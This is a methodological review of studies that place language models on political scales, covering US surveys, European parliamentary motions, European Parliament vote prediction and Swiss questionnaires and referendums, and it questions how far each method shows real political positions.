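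The researchers' other measure of inconsistency has a similar problem. They fit an item response theory model to the survey and treat more precise estimates of a respondent's position as a sign of inconsistency. They explain that the survey locates people near the middle most precisely because most of its questions divide people there. The measure therefore mostly reflects how close someone is to the centre, and a consistent centrist would look inconsistent.

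### Base and tuned versions

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, asking each survey question ten times and keeping the most common answer. Their published variances and percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
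| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

All three models became more liberal and more consistent after tuning. The greater consistency follows from the liberal shift, because when fewer than half of a model's answers are conservative, any further drop in that share automatically lowers the variance.

It is also unclear whether tuning changed the models' political positions or gave them positions for the first time. Tossing a coin for each of the 45 questions would usually give between 19 and 26 conservative answers, so Qwen's base result is what chance would produce, and Falcon's is not far from it. Only the base version of Llama clearly leaned left. The near-even splits of the Qwen and Falcon base models therefore do not show that they held liberal positions on some issues and conservative positions on others. Asking each question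 in several wordings would help to show whether they did.

Tuning appears to make a single left-right score a better summary of each model, since more of its answers point in one direction. It also makes the models more alike, with each tuned version giving eight or nine conservative answers and the versions differing mainly in which questions those are. Any second dimension found in a study of tuned models may therefore depend on a handful of answers per model. The comparison covers only three fairly small or old models, and the researchers call it exploratory.

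### Changing the prompt

Since every score depends on an assigned role, Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey with other prompts. They reworded the voter role in three ways, removed it, and asked the models to answer as language models. They used kappa to measure agreement between the new and original answers.

| Prompt | Questions with a usable answer | Kappa, all responses | Kappa, usable answers only |
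|---|---|---|---|
| Voter role, reworded | 87% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| No role | 81% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Answering as a language model | 74% | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Removing the role mainly increases refusals. When models answer as themselves, they give no usable answer to about 12 of the 46 questions. If a model gives conservative answers to a fifth of the questions under both prompts, a kappa of 0.67 means that it changes about one in ten of the remaining 34 answers, or three or four. These changes would often leave the model on the same side of the median voter, but they could easily alter its score on an issue with only four questions.

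The models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o's answers barely changed (a kappa of 0.82 when it answered as a language model), while Llama 3.1 70B's changed a great deal (0.32). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable answers under any of the alternative prompts. Kappa does not show whether a model's answers moved left or right.

The researchers describe their conclusions as broadly robust to these changes. That is reasonable for the finding that models resemble liberal voters, but the checks cover only the survey, and the second congressional axis comes from votes on bills, where the models were less stable. In a separate test with 31 models, reordering the answer options gave a median kappa of 0.88 for the 2022 survey questions and 0.81 for bills. Llama 3.2 1B was not the only exception, since DeepSeek 2 Lite scored only 0.23 on bills.

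### Ordinary conversations

People rarely ask a chatbot to vote on a bill, so Aldahoul and colleagues also tested how models respond to users' real questions. They took 1,019 short political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and gave each opening question to five other models. Three more models labelled each response, including ChatGPT's original, as liberal, conservative or neutral. The results cover the 883 conversations that all three could label, and at least two had to agree on each final label.

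| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |

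Most responses were neutral, and the rest were more often liberal than conservative for every model. This suggests that the leftward lean does not come only from forced choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave conservative answers on guns and abortion in the 2022 survey, but the judges labelled under 3% of its responses here conservative. It may avoid taking sides in conversation, or users may seldom raise those subjects.

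Grok's total is close to ChatGPT's because Grok gave more liberal responses and more conservative ones, which partly cancelled out. The researchers found it conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice and economic systems, and suggest a "libertarian-populist" profile. On the questionnaires used by Sakhawat and colleagues, however, the same model was economically right-wing and culturally liberal. Both studies suggest that a single left-right score summarizes Grok poorly, but they differ on which of its positions are conservative.

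About a third of Grok's conservative labels come from 66 of the conversations, in which users asked for alternative histories involving the Nazis. The judges labelled 59% of Grok's responses to these requests as conservative. A story in which Germany wins the war does not necessarily express a position on any current policy, so these labels may reflect how the judges classify such stories more than Grok's politics.

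The judges are a weak point. Their average agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.38. All three laboratories that supplied judges (OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral) also had a model among those being judged, although the researchers say that none did. The researchers included no human responses, so the table cannot show where any model would stand among American voters.

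## Models voting on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and colleagues had language models vote on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They converted the votes into scores on the economic and cultural axes of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES). Political scientists had already scored European parties separately on each axis, so the meaning of both was known. In the US Congress, which has fewer parties, votes now divide members along little more than one line, and researchers have to guess what any second axis means.

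They conclude that the models are economically centre-left and culturally progressive in all three countries. But on their Dutch map, the models are in the middle of the cultural scale, far from the progressive parties. This could be a real difference between the models' economic and cultural politics or a result of the method.

### The motions and the models

A motion is a formal proposal by a member of parliament that asks the government to act or expresses a view.

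| | Netherlands | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions | 2,701 | 10,584 | 2,480 |
| Period | 2022–2024 | 2018–2024 | 2016–2025 |
| Parties | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Choices | For, against | For, against | For, against, abstain |

The researchers kept only the part of each motion that proposes something, because the preamble usually argues for it. They told the models to answer only with a vote for or against the motion. The prompt assigned no role and named no party. A vote for counts as 1, a vote against as −1 and a Spanish abstention as 0.

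Eight general models voted on motions from all three countries. Six are small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and the other two are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. NorskGPT also voted on the Norwegian motions and Aguila-7B on the Spanish ones. All of them are far less capable than the models of late 2026.

Chen and colleagues say they included every motion voted on in the period, and argue that this avoids the selection bias of questionnaires. The Dutch set is probably far from complete, though. Louwerse and van Vonno (2024), in *Parliamentary Politics in the Netherlands*, report that Dutch members used more than 5,000 motions a year in the early 2020s, which would be about 15,000 over three years. Some motions never come to a vote, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

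### From votes to expert scores

To convert votes into CHES scores, the researchers used partial least squares (PLS), a form of regression suited to data with many more variables than cases. An invented parliament with four parties and four motions shows how it works on one axis:

| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Party D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' economic score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
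| Nationalise the railways | For | Against | Against | Against | −6 |
| Raise the top tax rate | For | For | Against | Against | −8 |
| Raise the minimum wage | For | For | For | Against | −6 |
| Hold an inquiry into the cabinet | For | Against | Against | For | 0 |

1. Subtract the average from each row. The experts' scores become −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the votes on the top tax rate stay at 1, 1, −1 and −1.
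2. For each motion, multiply each party's vote by its expert score and add the results. The tax motion gives −3 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −8, which is its weight. The minus sign means that voting for it is left-wing.
3. Multiply each party's votes by the weights and add them up. This gives the parties −20, −8, 8 and 20 on the first component.
4. Regress the experts' scores on the component. The fitted scores are 2.1, 3.8, 6.2 and 7.9, close to the experts' own.
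5. If large errors remain, repeat the process on what the first component left unexplained.

With two sets of expert scores, PLS chooses weights that suit both, and the final regression produces an economic score and a cultural score. The same weights and regression then convert a language model's votes into scores. In the example, a model that votes for the tax and minimum-wage motions and against nationalisation scores 3.8, the same as Party B, regardless of how it votes on the inquiry.

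Principal component analysis (PCA) would treat the inquiry differently because it uses only the votes. Suppose B and C are in government, so they oppose the inquiry while A and D support it. PCA's first component then accounts for 49% of the variance, and its second, dominated by the inquiry, accounts for 43%. PLS gives the inquiry no weight because the votes on it are unrelated to the experts' scores. The PLS axes therefore have known meanings, but the researchers fixed their number at two when they chose which expert scores to predict.

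They checked the map by leaving out one party at a time, fitting it to the others and predicting the missing party's scores from its votes. The predictions explained 81% to 97% of the variance in the experts' scores. If the parties' scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the typical error is about 1.1 points at 81% and 0.4 at 97%. Ridge regression, another way to predict scores from votes, was about as accurate and placed the models similarly.

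This is good evidence that votes can locate a party, but weaker evidence that they can locate it separately on two axes, because parties on the economic left tend to be culturally liberal. If the economic and cultural scores correlated at 0.9, perfect economic scores alone would still explain 81% of the variance in the cultural scores.

The check also tests only parties. With 15 or fewer parties and thousands of motions, infinitely many sets of weights would reproduce the parties' scores equally well, but they could place a model in different positions. PLS and ridge regression both build their weights from the parties' voting patterns. Any part of a model's voting that isn't a mixture of those patterns therefore has no effect on its position, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either describes the models well.

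### Where the models land

| | Position on the CHES map | Highest agreement with | Lowest agreement with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 to 6 on economics, 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK | PVV, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | Near the progressive parties on both axes | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | On a diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre | Left-wing parties | PP, Vox |

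On the Norwegian map, the models are close to Labour, the Socialist Left, the far-left Red party and the Greens. They are left of centre on both economics and culture, so a single left-right score would describe their positions almost as well as two axes do.

In the Netherlands, the models score about the same on economics as progressive parties such as D66 (social liberals), GroenLinks-PvdA (greens and social democrats) and Volt (pro-European liberals). On GAL-TAN, the cultural axis, those parties score about 1 to 2, while the models score 5 to 6, close to the Christian democratic CDA, the ChristenUnie and DENK. Chen and colleagues describe these three parties as moderate or mildly traditional. If the map is taken literally, the models share the progressive parties' economics but not their cultural politics, a difference that a single score would hide.

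In the Spanish results, the models lie along a diagonal, so a model's economic score almost determines its cultural score. They are closest to the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts. The method used to draw the map may have produced this diagonal. If PLS used only one component, that component would determine both scores, and every voter would fall exactly on a straight line. The paper does not state how many components it used. With two, voters would still fall close to a line if the second had little effect on their scores.

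The parties' own positions make a diagonal more likely in Spain than in the Netherlands. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, describe Vox as much further right on economics than the Dutch PVV, although both are radical right parties. Vox therefore helps to strengthen the correlation between the two axes in Spain, while the PVV weakens it in the Netherlands.

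The models' closeness to the Catalan parties also isn't evidence of sympathy for Catalan independence. Spanish parties disagree about regional autonomy as well as about economics and culture, and neither CHES axis on the map measures positions on regional autonomy.

### Does the Dutch map show cultural moderation?

CHES scales run from 0 to 10, so the Dutch models are near the middle on both axes, where random votes would also tend to put them. In the four-party example, a model that tossed a coin for every motion would average 5, the parties' mean score. Its score could vary widely with only four motions, but over thousands it would tend to be close to 5.

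Partly random votes move a model part of the way to the middle. Suppose the parties average 5 on both axes, coin-tossing also leads to 5, and a model votes with a certain progressive party in a share p of cases, chosen at random. Its distance from the middle is then 2p − 1 times the party's distance. If the party scores 4 on economics and 1.5 on GAL-TAN, the model's scores are:

| Votes shared with the party | Model's economic score | Model's GAL-TAN score |
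|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 65% | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The model's economic score hardly changes because the party was already close to the middle, but its cultural score moves by 3.5 points. A model with weak but consistently progressive votes would therefore appear to agree with the party on economics and be more moderate on culture, even though it made errors equally often on both.

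The agreement figures fit this explanation better than real moderation. If the models held the CDA's or the ChristenUnie's positions, they should vote with those parties most often. Instead, they agree most with the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA and DENK, and the Party for the Animals and GroenLinks-PvdA are at the GAL end of the cultural axis. A diluted left-wing voting record would produce both the high agreement with left-wing parties and the position in the middle.

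Random error cannot be the whole explanation, however. To reach 5 or more in the table, a model would have to vote with the progressive party no more often than a coin toss would. The researchers also measured each model's certainty by comparing the probabilities it gave to "for" and "against", with 0.5 meaning complete indecision and 1 complete certainty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini usually scored close to 1, while Llama 2 and several other small models scored much lower. If indecision had pulled the small models to the middle, the two GPT models should stand apart from them on the Dutch map, but Chen and colleagues describe one tight cluster.

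A model can also be certain for reasons unrelated to ideology. Barmettler found two models that voted No in Swiss referendums almost regardless of the proposal. A habit of voting Yes would matter just as much here. In the four-party example, a model that approved every motion would score 2.1, level with the most left-wing party, because all the economic motions come from the left. In a parliament where the right proposed most of the motions, approving every motion would put the model on the right.

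Such a habit can also make a model appear to agree with particular parties. Suppose a model votes for 80% of motions regardless of their content. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement with a party that also supports 80% of motions, but only 44% agreement with a party that supports 40%. The paper doesn't correct its agreement scores for this or list how often each model voted for a motion.

Researchers could test these explanations with the existing data by placing random votes, votes in favour of every motion, and scrambled party voting records on the Dutch map. They could also sort the motions by subject. The models' cultural moderation is real if they side with GroenLinks-PvdA on taxes but with the CDA on immigration, and probably isn't if they side with GroenLinks-PvdA about equally often on both.

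### Government and opposition

Parties' votes are an imperfect guide to their opinions, because governing parties vote to support the government. Louwerse and van Vonno report that Dutch votes depend on both left-right ideology and the division between coalition and opposition. They also report that governing parties are less likely than opposition parties to back motions that match their own stated positions, partly because they don't want to limit what a minister can do.

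This affects the comparison with D66, which governed with the CDA, the ChristenUnie and the right-wing liberal VVD until July 2024. A model that shared all of D66's opinions would support motions that D66 voted down out of loyalty to the coalition, and would then appear closer to opposition parties such as the Socialist Party. But the models agreed very little with Forum for Democracy, which was also in opposition throughout the period, so the opposition's voting habits don't explain the whole pattern.

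Motions are especially prone to this problem. *A Divided House* (Vorsteveld, 2023), a master's thesis on all Dutch votes from 2017 to 2021, found that the split between coalition and opposition was more dominant on motions, while the left-right split was stronger on bills, budgets and amendments.

Older evidence also suggests that Dutch votes may contain little separate information about culture. *The dimensionality of voting behaviour in two European parliaments* (2011) covers several decades of party votes in the Netherlands and Denmark. It finds that a single dimension mostly describes them, and that this dimension gradually absorbed newer issues such as immigration and European integration. New parties added dimensions only temporarily. If a single dimension still mostly described Dutch votes in 2022–2024, the Dutch map would have to separate economics from culture using fairly small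 differences between parties' voting records.

The problem may be less serious in Norway. Hix and Noury (2016), in *Government-opposition or left-right*, compared 16 legislatures and found that in most of them, being in government or opposition influenced votes more than left-right position did. The exceptions included parliamentary systems with minority governments, which have to find support issue by issue. Norway was not among the 16, but it usually has minority governments, so its votes may reflect policy more closely. Its sample of motions is also about four times as large as either of the others. Both are reasons to trust the Norwegian map somewhat more than the Dutch one.

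In Norway, left and right blocs have tended to take turns in government. Louwerse, Otjes and colleagues studied the Netherlands and Sweden in *Reaching across the aisle* and found a sharper division between government and opposition under more ideologically extreme cabinets. When a left-wing government faces a right-wing opposition, the same vote can express ideology, loyalty to the government or opposition, or both. A map that fits the parties well therefore doesn't show whether a model's votes resemble ideological voting, loyal voting or a mix of the two.

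### Changing the wording

Chen and colleagues repeated the Dutch and Norwegian votes with five changes to the prompt. They added detail, reversed the order of the two options, and replaced "for" and "against" with "agree" and "disagree", "support" and "oppose", or "favorable" and "detrimental". Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Llama 2 changed the most votes, while the two GPT models rarely changed a vote. The models' positions on the map and their agreement with parties hardly changed.

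The positions are therefore stable across these wordings, but this stability does not show that they are political. A few random changes among thousands of votes largely cancel out, and a general tendency to approve motions could persist through all five changes. The researchers also did not change the motions themselves. Reversing some of them, as Ceron and colleagues did with questionnaire statements, would show whether a model that supports a proposal also rejects its opposite.

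Mistral-7B failed to give a usable vote on 14.92% of the Dutch motions, or about 400 of them. Every other rate of invalid answers was below 1%.

### Adding a party's name

In a separate experiment, the researchers told each model that a motion came from a particular party. They repeated this for every party in the parliament, whoever had really proposed the motion, and compared the votes with those cast when the prompt named no party. Their entity bias index is the change in the share of votes for:

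index = 100 × (votes for with the party named − votes for without it) / number of motions

If naming Vox turned 80 votes out of 1,000 from "for" to "against" and 30 from "against" to "for", the index would be −5.

Naming a right-wing party usually lowered the models' support for a motion. This happened with the VVD, the orthodox Protestant SGP, the PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, and the effect was similar for the Conservatives and Progress Party in Norway and for the PP and Vox in Spain. It was clearest for Llama 3 and the two GPT models, and GPT-4o mini showed it strongly in all three countries. When naming a party raised support, the increase was generally smaller and less closely related to ideology.

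The Dutch results give a little evidence about the number of axes. The VVD is on the right mainly because it supports free markets, and the SGP mainly because of its religious conservatism. The models responded negatively to both names, so they seem to treat right-wing parties as a single category. A model could still have separate economic and cultural positions when the prompt names no party.

Some of the changes look more like reactions to a longer prompt than political preferences. Mistral-7B became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party, and DeepSeek-7B did the same for Spanish parties. Llama 2 and Falcon3-7B became more supportive of motions from all the Spanish parties. NorskGPT favoured the Socialist Left but responded negatively to both the Red party and the Conservatives. A prompt naming an invented party would have shown how much any party name changes the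 votes. Without that control, the differences between parties are more informative than the size of the change for any one party.

It is also debatable whether every such change is a bias. A short motion to "review asylum procedures" may mean something different coming from the PVV than from GroenLinks-PvdA, and a human legislator would take that into account. Still, the finding suggests that a model's position could change if prompts included the sponsors' names, as real parliamentary documents do.

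### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

A related benchmark tests how well models predict politicians' votes. In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave five models the topic of a debate and a speech by a member of the European Parliament, and told them to act as the member and state a voting position. The correct answer was the member's recorded vote, so a model that gave its own opinion instead would be wrong whenever the two differed.

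GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time. Guessing at random would be right about half the time, and always choosing the member's group's usual vote 65.3%. Accuracy varied between political groups, and the researchers also tested whether it improved when the prompt named the member's group:

| Political group | Llama 3.2 3B, group not named | GPT-4o, group not named | GPT-4o, group named |
|---|---|---|---|
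| The Left | 47.4% | 75.2% | 77.4% |
| Greens | 61.4% | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| Social democrats | 88.9% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Liberals | 86.3% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Christian democrats and centre right | 81.3% | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Conservatives | 53.6% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Far right | 60.0% | 86.1% | 88.6% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the high accuracy for moderate groups as a left-centrist bias in the models, but their own figures make this hard to accept. GPT-4o predicted the far right's votes far better than the Greens', which is poor evidence that it sympathises more with the far right. Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches may be more uniform or direct, which would make the votes easier to predict.

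A tendency to answer "for" could explain the apparent centrism of Llama 3.2 3B. It was much better at identifying votes for than votes against, which would raise its accuracy on any group that usually supports proposals. When the researchers removed the speeches and left only the topic and the member's gender, both Llama and GPT-4o answered "for" almost every time. Their accuracy fell to about 50%, because half the votes in the test were against. The drop suggests that neither model had simply memorised the results.

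## Swiss policy questions and Swiss referendums put to the same models

Studies that use questionnaires often place models differently from studies that use real votes, but the two kinds of study usually test different models in different countries. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler gave the same models a Swiss election questionnaire and proposals from Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but agreed most with centre parties on the referendums. Barmettler concludes that the leftward lean appears on abstract questions and largely disappears on concrete decisions. However, the questionnaire is less abstract than this conclusion suggests, and several other explanations for the difference are at least as plausible.

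### The questionnaire and the ballot

Smartvote is a Swiss voting advice application that matches voters with individual candidates. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) describes the 75 questions used in 2023. Sixty are about policies, seven are about general values, and eight are about the budget. The policy questions offer four answers (yes, rather yes, rather no, no). Barmettler's models answered 67 questions, the same number as the policy and value questions combined.

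Sixty-six models answered in German, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the lower house. Answers range from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". The agreement score squares the difference between two answers, so one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones.

The second instrument consists of 48 federal referendums from 2021 to 2025. Swiss citizens vote on constitutional amendments, laws challenged by a petition of at least 50,000 people, and citizens' own proposals, called popular initiatives. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, voted in German, French, Italian and Romansh, with a brief, detailed or full description of each proposal. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. The main comparison covers only eight models because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused too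 often.

### A tight cluster on the Smartvote map

The map comes from a principal component analysis of the members' answers. The first component explains 58.2% of the variance and the second 8.6%. The first component also puts the six main parties almost exactly in their usual left-right order, so a single axis summarises the Swiss parliament's answers fairly well.

The meaning of the second component is less clear. Smartvote maps candidates on two axes of its own, estimated from the answers. Its *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) describes the second axis as often cultural but much more mixed than the first, and calls the label "liberal–conservative" a subjective choice. Barmettler's second component comes from a different method and may not match that axis.

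The models' average position is 128.3 units to the left of the average member on the first component and 131.2 units away on the map as a whole, which implies a distance of about 27 units on the second component. Members differ much less on the second component, where their standard deviation is only 38% as large as on the first. Relative to these standard deviations, the models' shift on the second component is a little over half the size of their shift to the left. A single left-right score therefore leaves out part of what distinguishes the models from the average member.

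The models' average position is closest to that of the Green Liberals (GLP), who combine environmentalism and social liberalism with support for free markets. In an older test, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) gave ChatGPT the 30-question version, and seven of the 12 candidates closest to it were also Green Liberals.

Individual answers help to explain this. *Political bias in language models* (Barmettler, 2025) lists the questions with the answers of the parties and four older models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1 all sided with the Social Democrats and Greens on health-insurance subsidies and equal-pay checks. But they all sided with the Green Liberals and the right-wing liberal FDP on raising the retirement age and letting households choose their electricity supplier. All four questions are broadly economic, so the split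 in their answers lies within one axis, as Ceron and colleagues also found.

Among the 66 newer models, the lean to the left was significant in nine of 13 subject areas and strongest on health, the environment and education. It was not significant on society and ethics, which are central to the cultural axis, but the models are not necessarily culturally conservative. For example, every major party except the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) supported equal treatment of same-sex couples, so a model had little room to be more liberal than the average member.

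The models are also very alike. They are less spread out on the first component than the members of most parties. The leading models have an agreement score of 92.3% with one another, compared with 88.6% for members of the same party. A model's country of origin and whether its weights are open made no detectable difference. The scoring may exaggerate the similarity, though. If one model answered "rather yes" to every question and another "rather no", they would disagree on every question and still score 75%. Politicians who use the stronger answers lose more points when they disagree.

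### The reversal on referendums

To compare the two instruments, Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right: Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals, Centre, FDP and SVP. For each of the eight models, a rank correlation shows whether the model's agreement with the parties rises or falls from left to right. A value of −1 means the model agrees less with each successive party to the right.

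The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. On the referendums, most of the models agreed most with the Centre or the FDP and less with the parties at either end. A rank correlation describes this pattern badly, so the positive figure does not mean that the models became right-wing. The models preferred the Social Democrats to the Centre by only 4.1 percentage points on Smartvote, but preferred the Centre by 21.6 points on the referendums.

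Barmettler also tested whether the models furthest left on Smartvote sided most with the Social Democrats over the SVP on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, so they did not. With only eight models, however, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.6, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The models also took similar positions on Smartvote, leaving little variation from which to predict their referendum answers.

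Politicians' questionnaire answers predict their later votes well. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009), in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, matched 34 Smartvote questions with later National Council votes on the same or nearly the same proposal. Members voted as they had answered about 85% of the time. Barmettler's two instruments cover different proposals, so some of the gap could come from the choice of subjects. Matching the questions in the same way would better test whether models favour a policy in principle but reject it in practice.

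The questionnaire isn't very abstract either. Only seven of the 67 questions are statements of general values. The others include questions about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, a ban on new combustion-engine cars from 2035, an army of at least 120,000 soldiers and a popular initiative to cut television and radio fees. Barmettler's example of an abstract question, whether Switzerland should expand renewable energy, is not on the published list. The closest question is whether to relax environmental and landscape protection to expand renewables, which is an explicit trade-off.

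### Other explanations for the gap

The spatial model of voting suggests one explanation that requires no change in the language models' politics. Suppose current law is at 5 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and an initiative would move it to 0. A party at 2 is closer to the initiative and supports it. A voter at 3 is closer to current law and opposes it, along with the centre parties. On a questionnaire scored by distance, the same voter would be closest to the party at 2. A moderately left-wing model could therefore appear closest to the left on Smartvote and to the centre in referendums.

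This explanation works only if many of the left's proposals go far beyond current law. Voters do seem reluctant to accept popular initiatives. Since 1848 they have approved 11% of initiatives, compared with 58% of challenged laws and 75% of mandatory referendums, according to *Politics* (2024), a leaflet from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office (FSO). Barmettler could test the explanation by calculating agreement separately for initiatives and for laws passed by parliament.

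The answer scale may also contribute, because Smartvote gives partial credit for near agreement and a referendum does not. Barmettler accepts that this may explain some of the fall in agreement, which affected all six parties, but replies that the comparison depends on which party a model agrees with most. All 66 models kept their left-to-right pattern on Smartvote when agreement was recalculated without squaring the differences, but that check still used the four-point scale. Converting the Smartvote answers to yes or no, then comparing them with each party's majority answer, would make the two instruments more alike.

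The referendum prompts also contained more information, including government-written summaries that present both sides, which might push a model towards the middle. Barmettler responds that the models gave the same vote 81% to 96% of the time whether the description was brief, detailed or complete. Adding more text therefore changed little, but this comparison doesn't show how the models would have voted on a bare question without official wording.

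The most serious alternative explanation is that some models had memorized the referendum results. The votes were public, and news coverage of them was probably in the training data.

| Model | Votes matching the popular result | Same vote in all four languages | "Yes" votes, in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 83.3% | 45% |
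| Command A | 79.2% | 77.1% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 58.3% | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 50.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 81.2% | 54% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 83.3% | 6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched the result in 12 of the 13 votes in which the winning side got less than 55%. Someone with typical Swiss opinions could predict the lopsided votes, but the close ones should be much harder.

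Barmettler makes two arguments against memorisation as the explanation. The first is that models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, whose results they can't have memorised. Command A fell from 80% to 75%, and Llama from 75% to 62.5%. But each of the later figures is based on only eight referendums, so a single referendum changes it by 12.5 points. The test also can't be applied to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models most likely to have memorised the results, because they came out in 2026, after the last of the 48 referendums.

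The second argument is that memorised results would not determine which party a model agrees with. This is wrong, because Swiss voters themselves side with the centre. Wagschal (2023), in *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz und die Wirkung auf die Staatstätigkeit*, calculated how often each party's recommendation matched the result between 2000 and 2022:

| Party | Recommendations that matched the result |
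|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 50.3% |
| Greens | 47.0% |
| Green Liberals | 71.7% |
| Centre | 79.1% |
| FDP | 78.6% |
| SVP | 61.6% |

A voter who copied the results would have agreed most with the Centre, and the rank correlation would have been +0.54, higher than the models' average. The periods overlap only partly, and Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals despite matching 46 of the 48 results, so the parties' success rates may have been different in Barmettler's sample. Calculating the success rates for the same 48 votes would show how much of the reversal could be due to memory.

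Memorized referendum results can't fully explain the answers. DeepSeek matched fewer than 70% of the results but agreed with the Federal Council, the Swiss government, 89.1% of the time. It may have followed the official summaries, or its answers may lean toward the same centrist positions as the government's.

The small sample weakens the attempt to predict referendum votes from Smartvote positions more than it weakens the evidence for the reversal. All eight models moved in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models. But that p-value does not account for the choice of referendums, and a different set of 48 could have produced a different pattern.

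### Voting No on nearly everything

Grok voted No on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%. Barmettler sorted 40 of the 48 referendums by whether a Yes was the progressive choice (23) or the conservative choice (17). The other eight were mixed. Neither model distinguished much between the two kinds. The table compares them with three invented voters:

| Voter | Yes to progressive proposals | Yes to conservative proposals | Difference | Average |
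|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 9% | 6% | 3 | 7% |
| Mistral | 22% | 12% | 10 | 17% |
| Consistent progressive | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Supporter of every proposal | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The difference between the two rates measures political direction, and the average measures willingness to accept change. On a left-right scale, Grok, the coin-tosser and the supporter of every proposal would all be close to the centre. A cultural axis would not separate them either, because a voter who rejects both higher taxes and tax cuts, and both looser and stricter immigration rules, leans neither way on either axis. Measuring attachment to the status quo would require a separate axis.

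Among Swiss voters, this axis would probably be related to left and right. Wagschal reports that supporters of left-wing parties follow their party's Yes recommendations more closely, and its No recommendations less closely, than supporters of centre-right parties do.

Barmettler describes the two models' behaviour as change-aversion and thinks a milder form of it could help explain the reversal, since left-wing parties recommend change more often. But the other six models voted Yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals, which is not significantly different from half, so extreme change-aversion can't explain why they also moved away from the left.

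It is also uncertain whether Grok and Mistral prefer the status quo or just tend to answer "No". A No vote always keeps current law, so the referendum results fit both explanations. Rewording each proposal as "Should the current law stay in force?" would help distinguish them, because a model that prefers the status quo would then answer Yes. Grok's share of Yes votes also rose from 6% with the brief description to 25% with the full text, so it may have voted No in some cases because it had little information.

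### Different answers in different languages

Mistral's tendency to vote No varied with the language. It voted Yes 17% of the time in German, 19% in French, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh. It refused to answer 20 of the 48 questions in Romansh, and counting those refusals as No would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%, still far above the German one. (Barmettler gives 41%, but 82% of 28 answers is 23 Yes votes, or 48% of all 48 questions.) Llama voted Yes 65% of the time in German and 94% in Italian.

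The changes do not seem to reflect Swiss politics. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the models' German and French answers did not diverge on the proposals that divided those cantons. Barmettler suspects that the models' answers in Romansh and Italian are more random because they had less text in those languages to learn from. Llama's large swing towards Yes in Italian suggests that its general tendency to answer Yes also changed, since purely random answers would be close to half Yes and half No.

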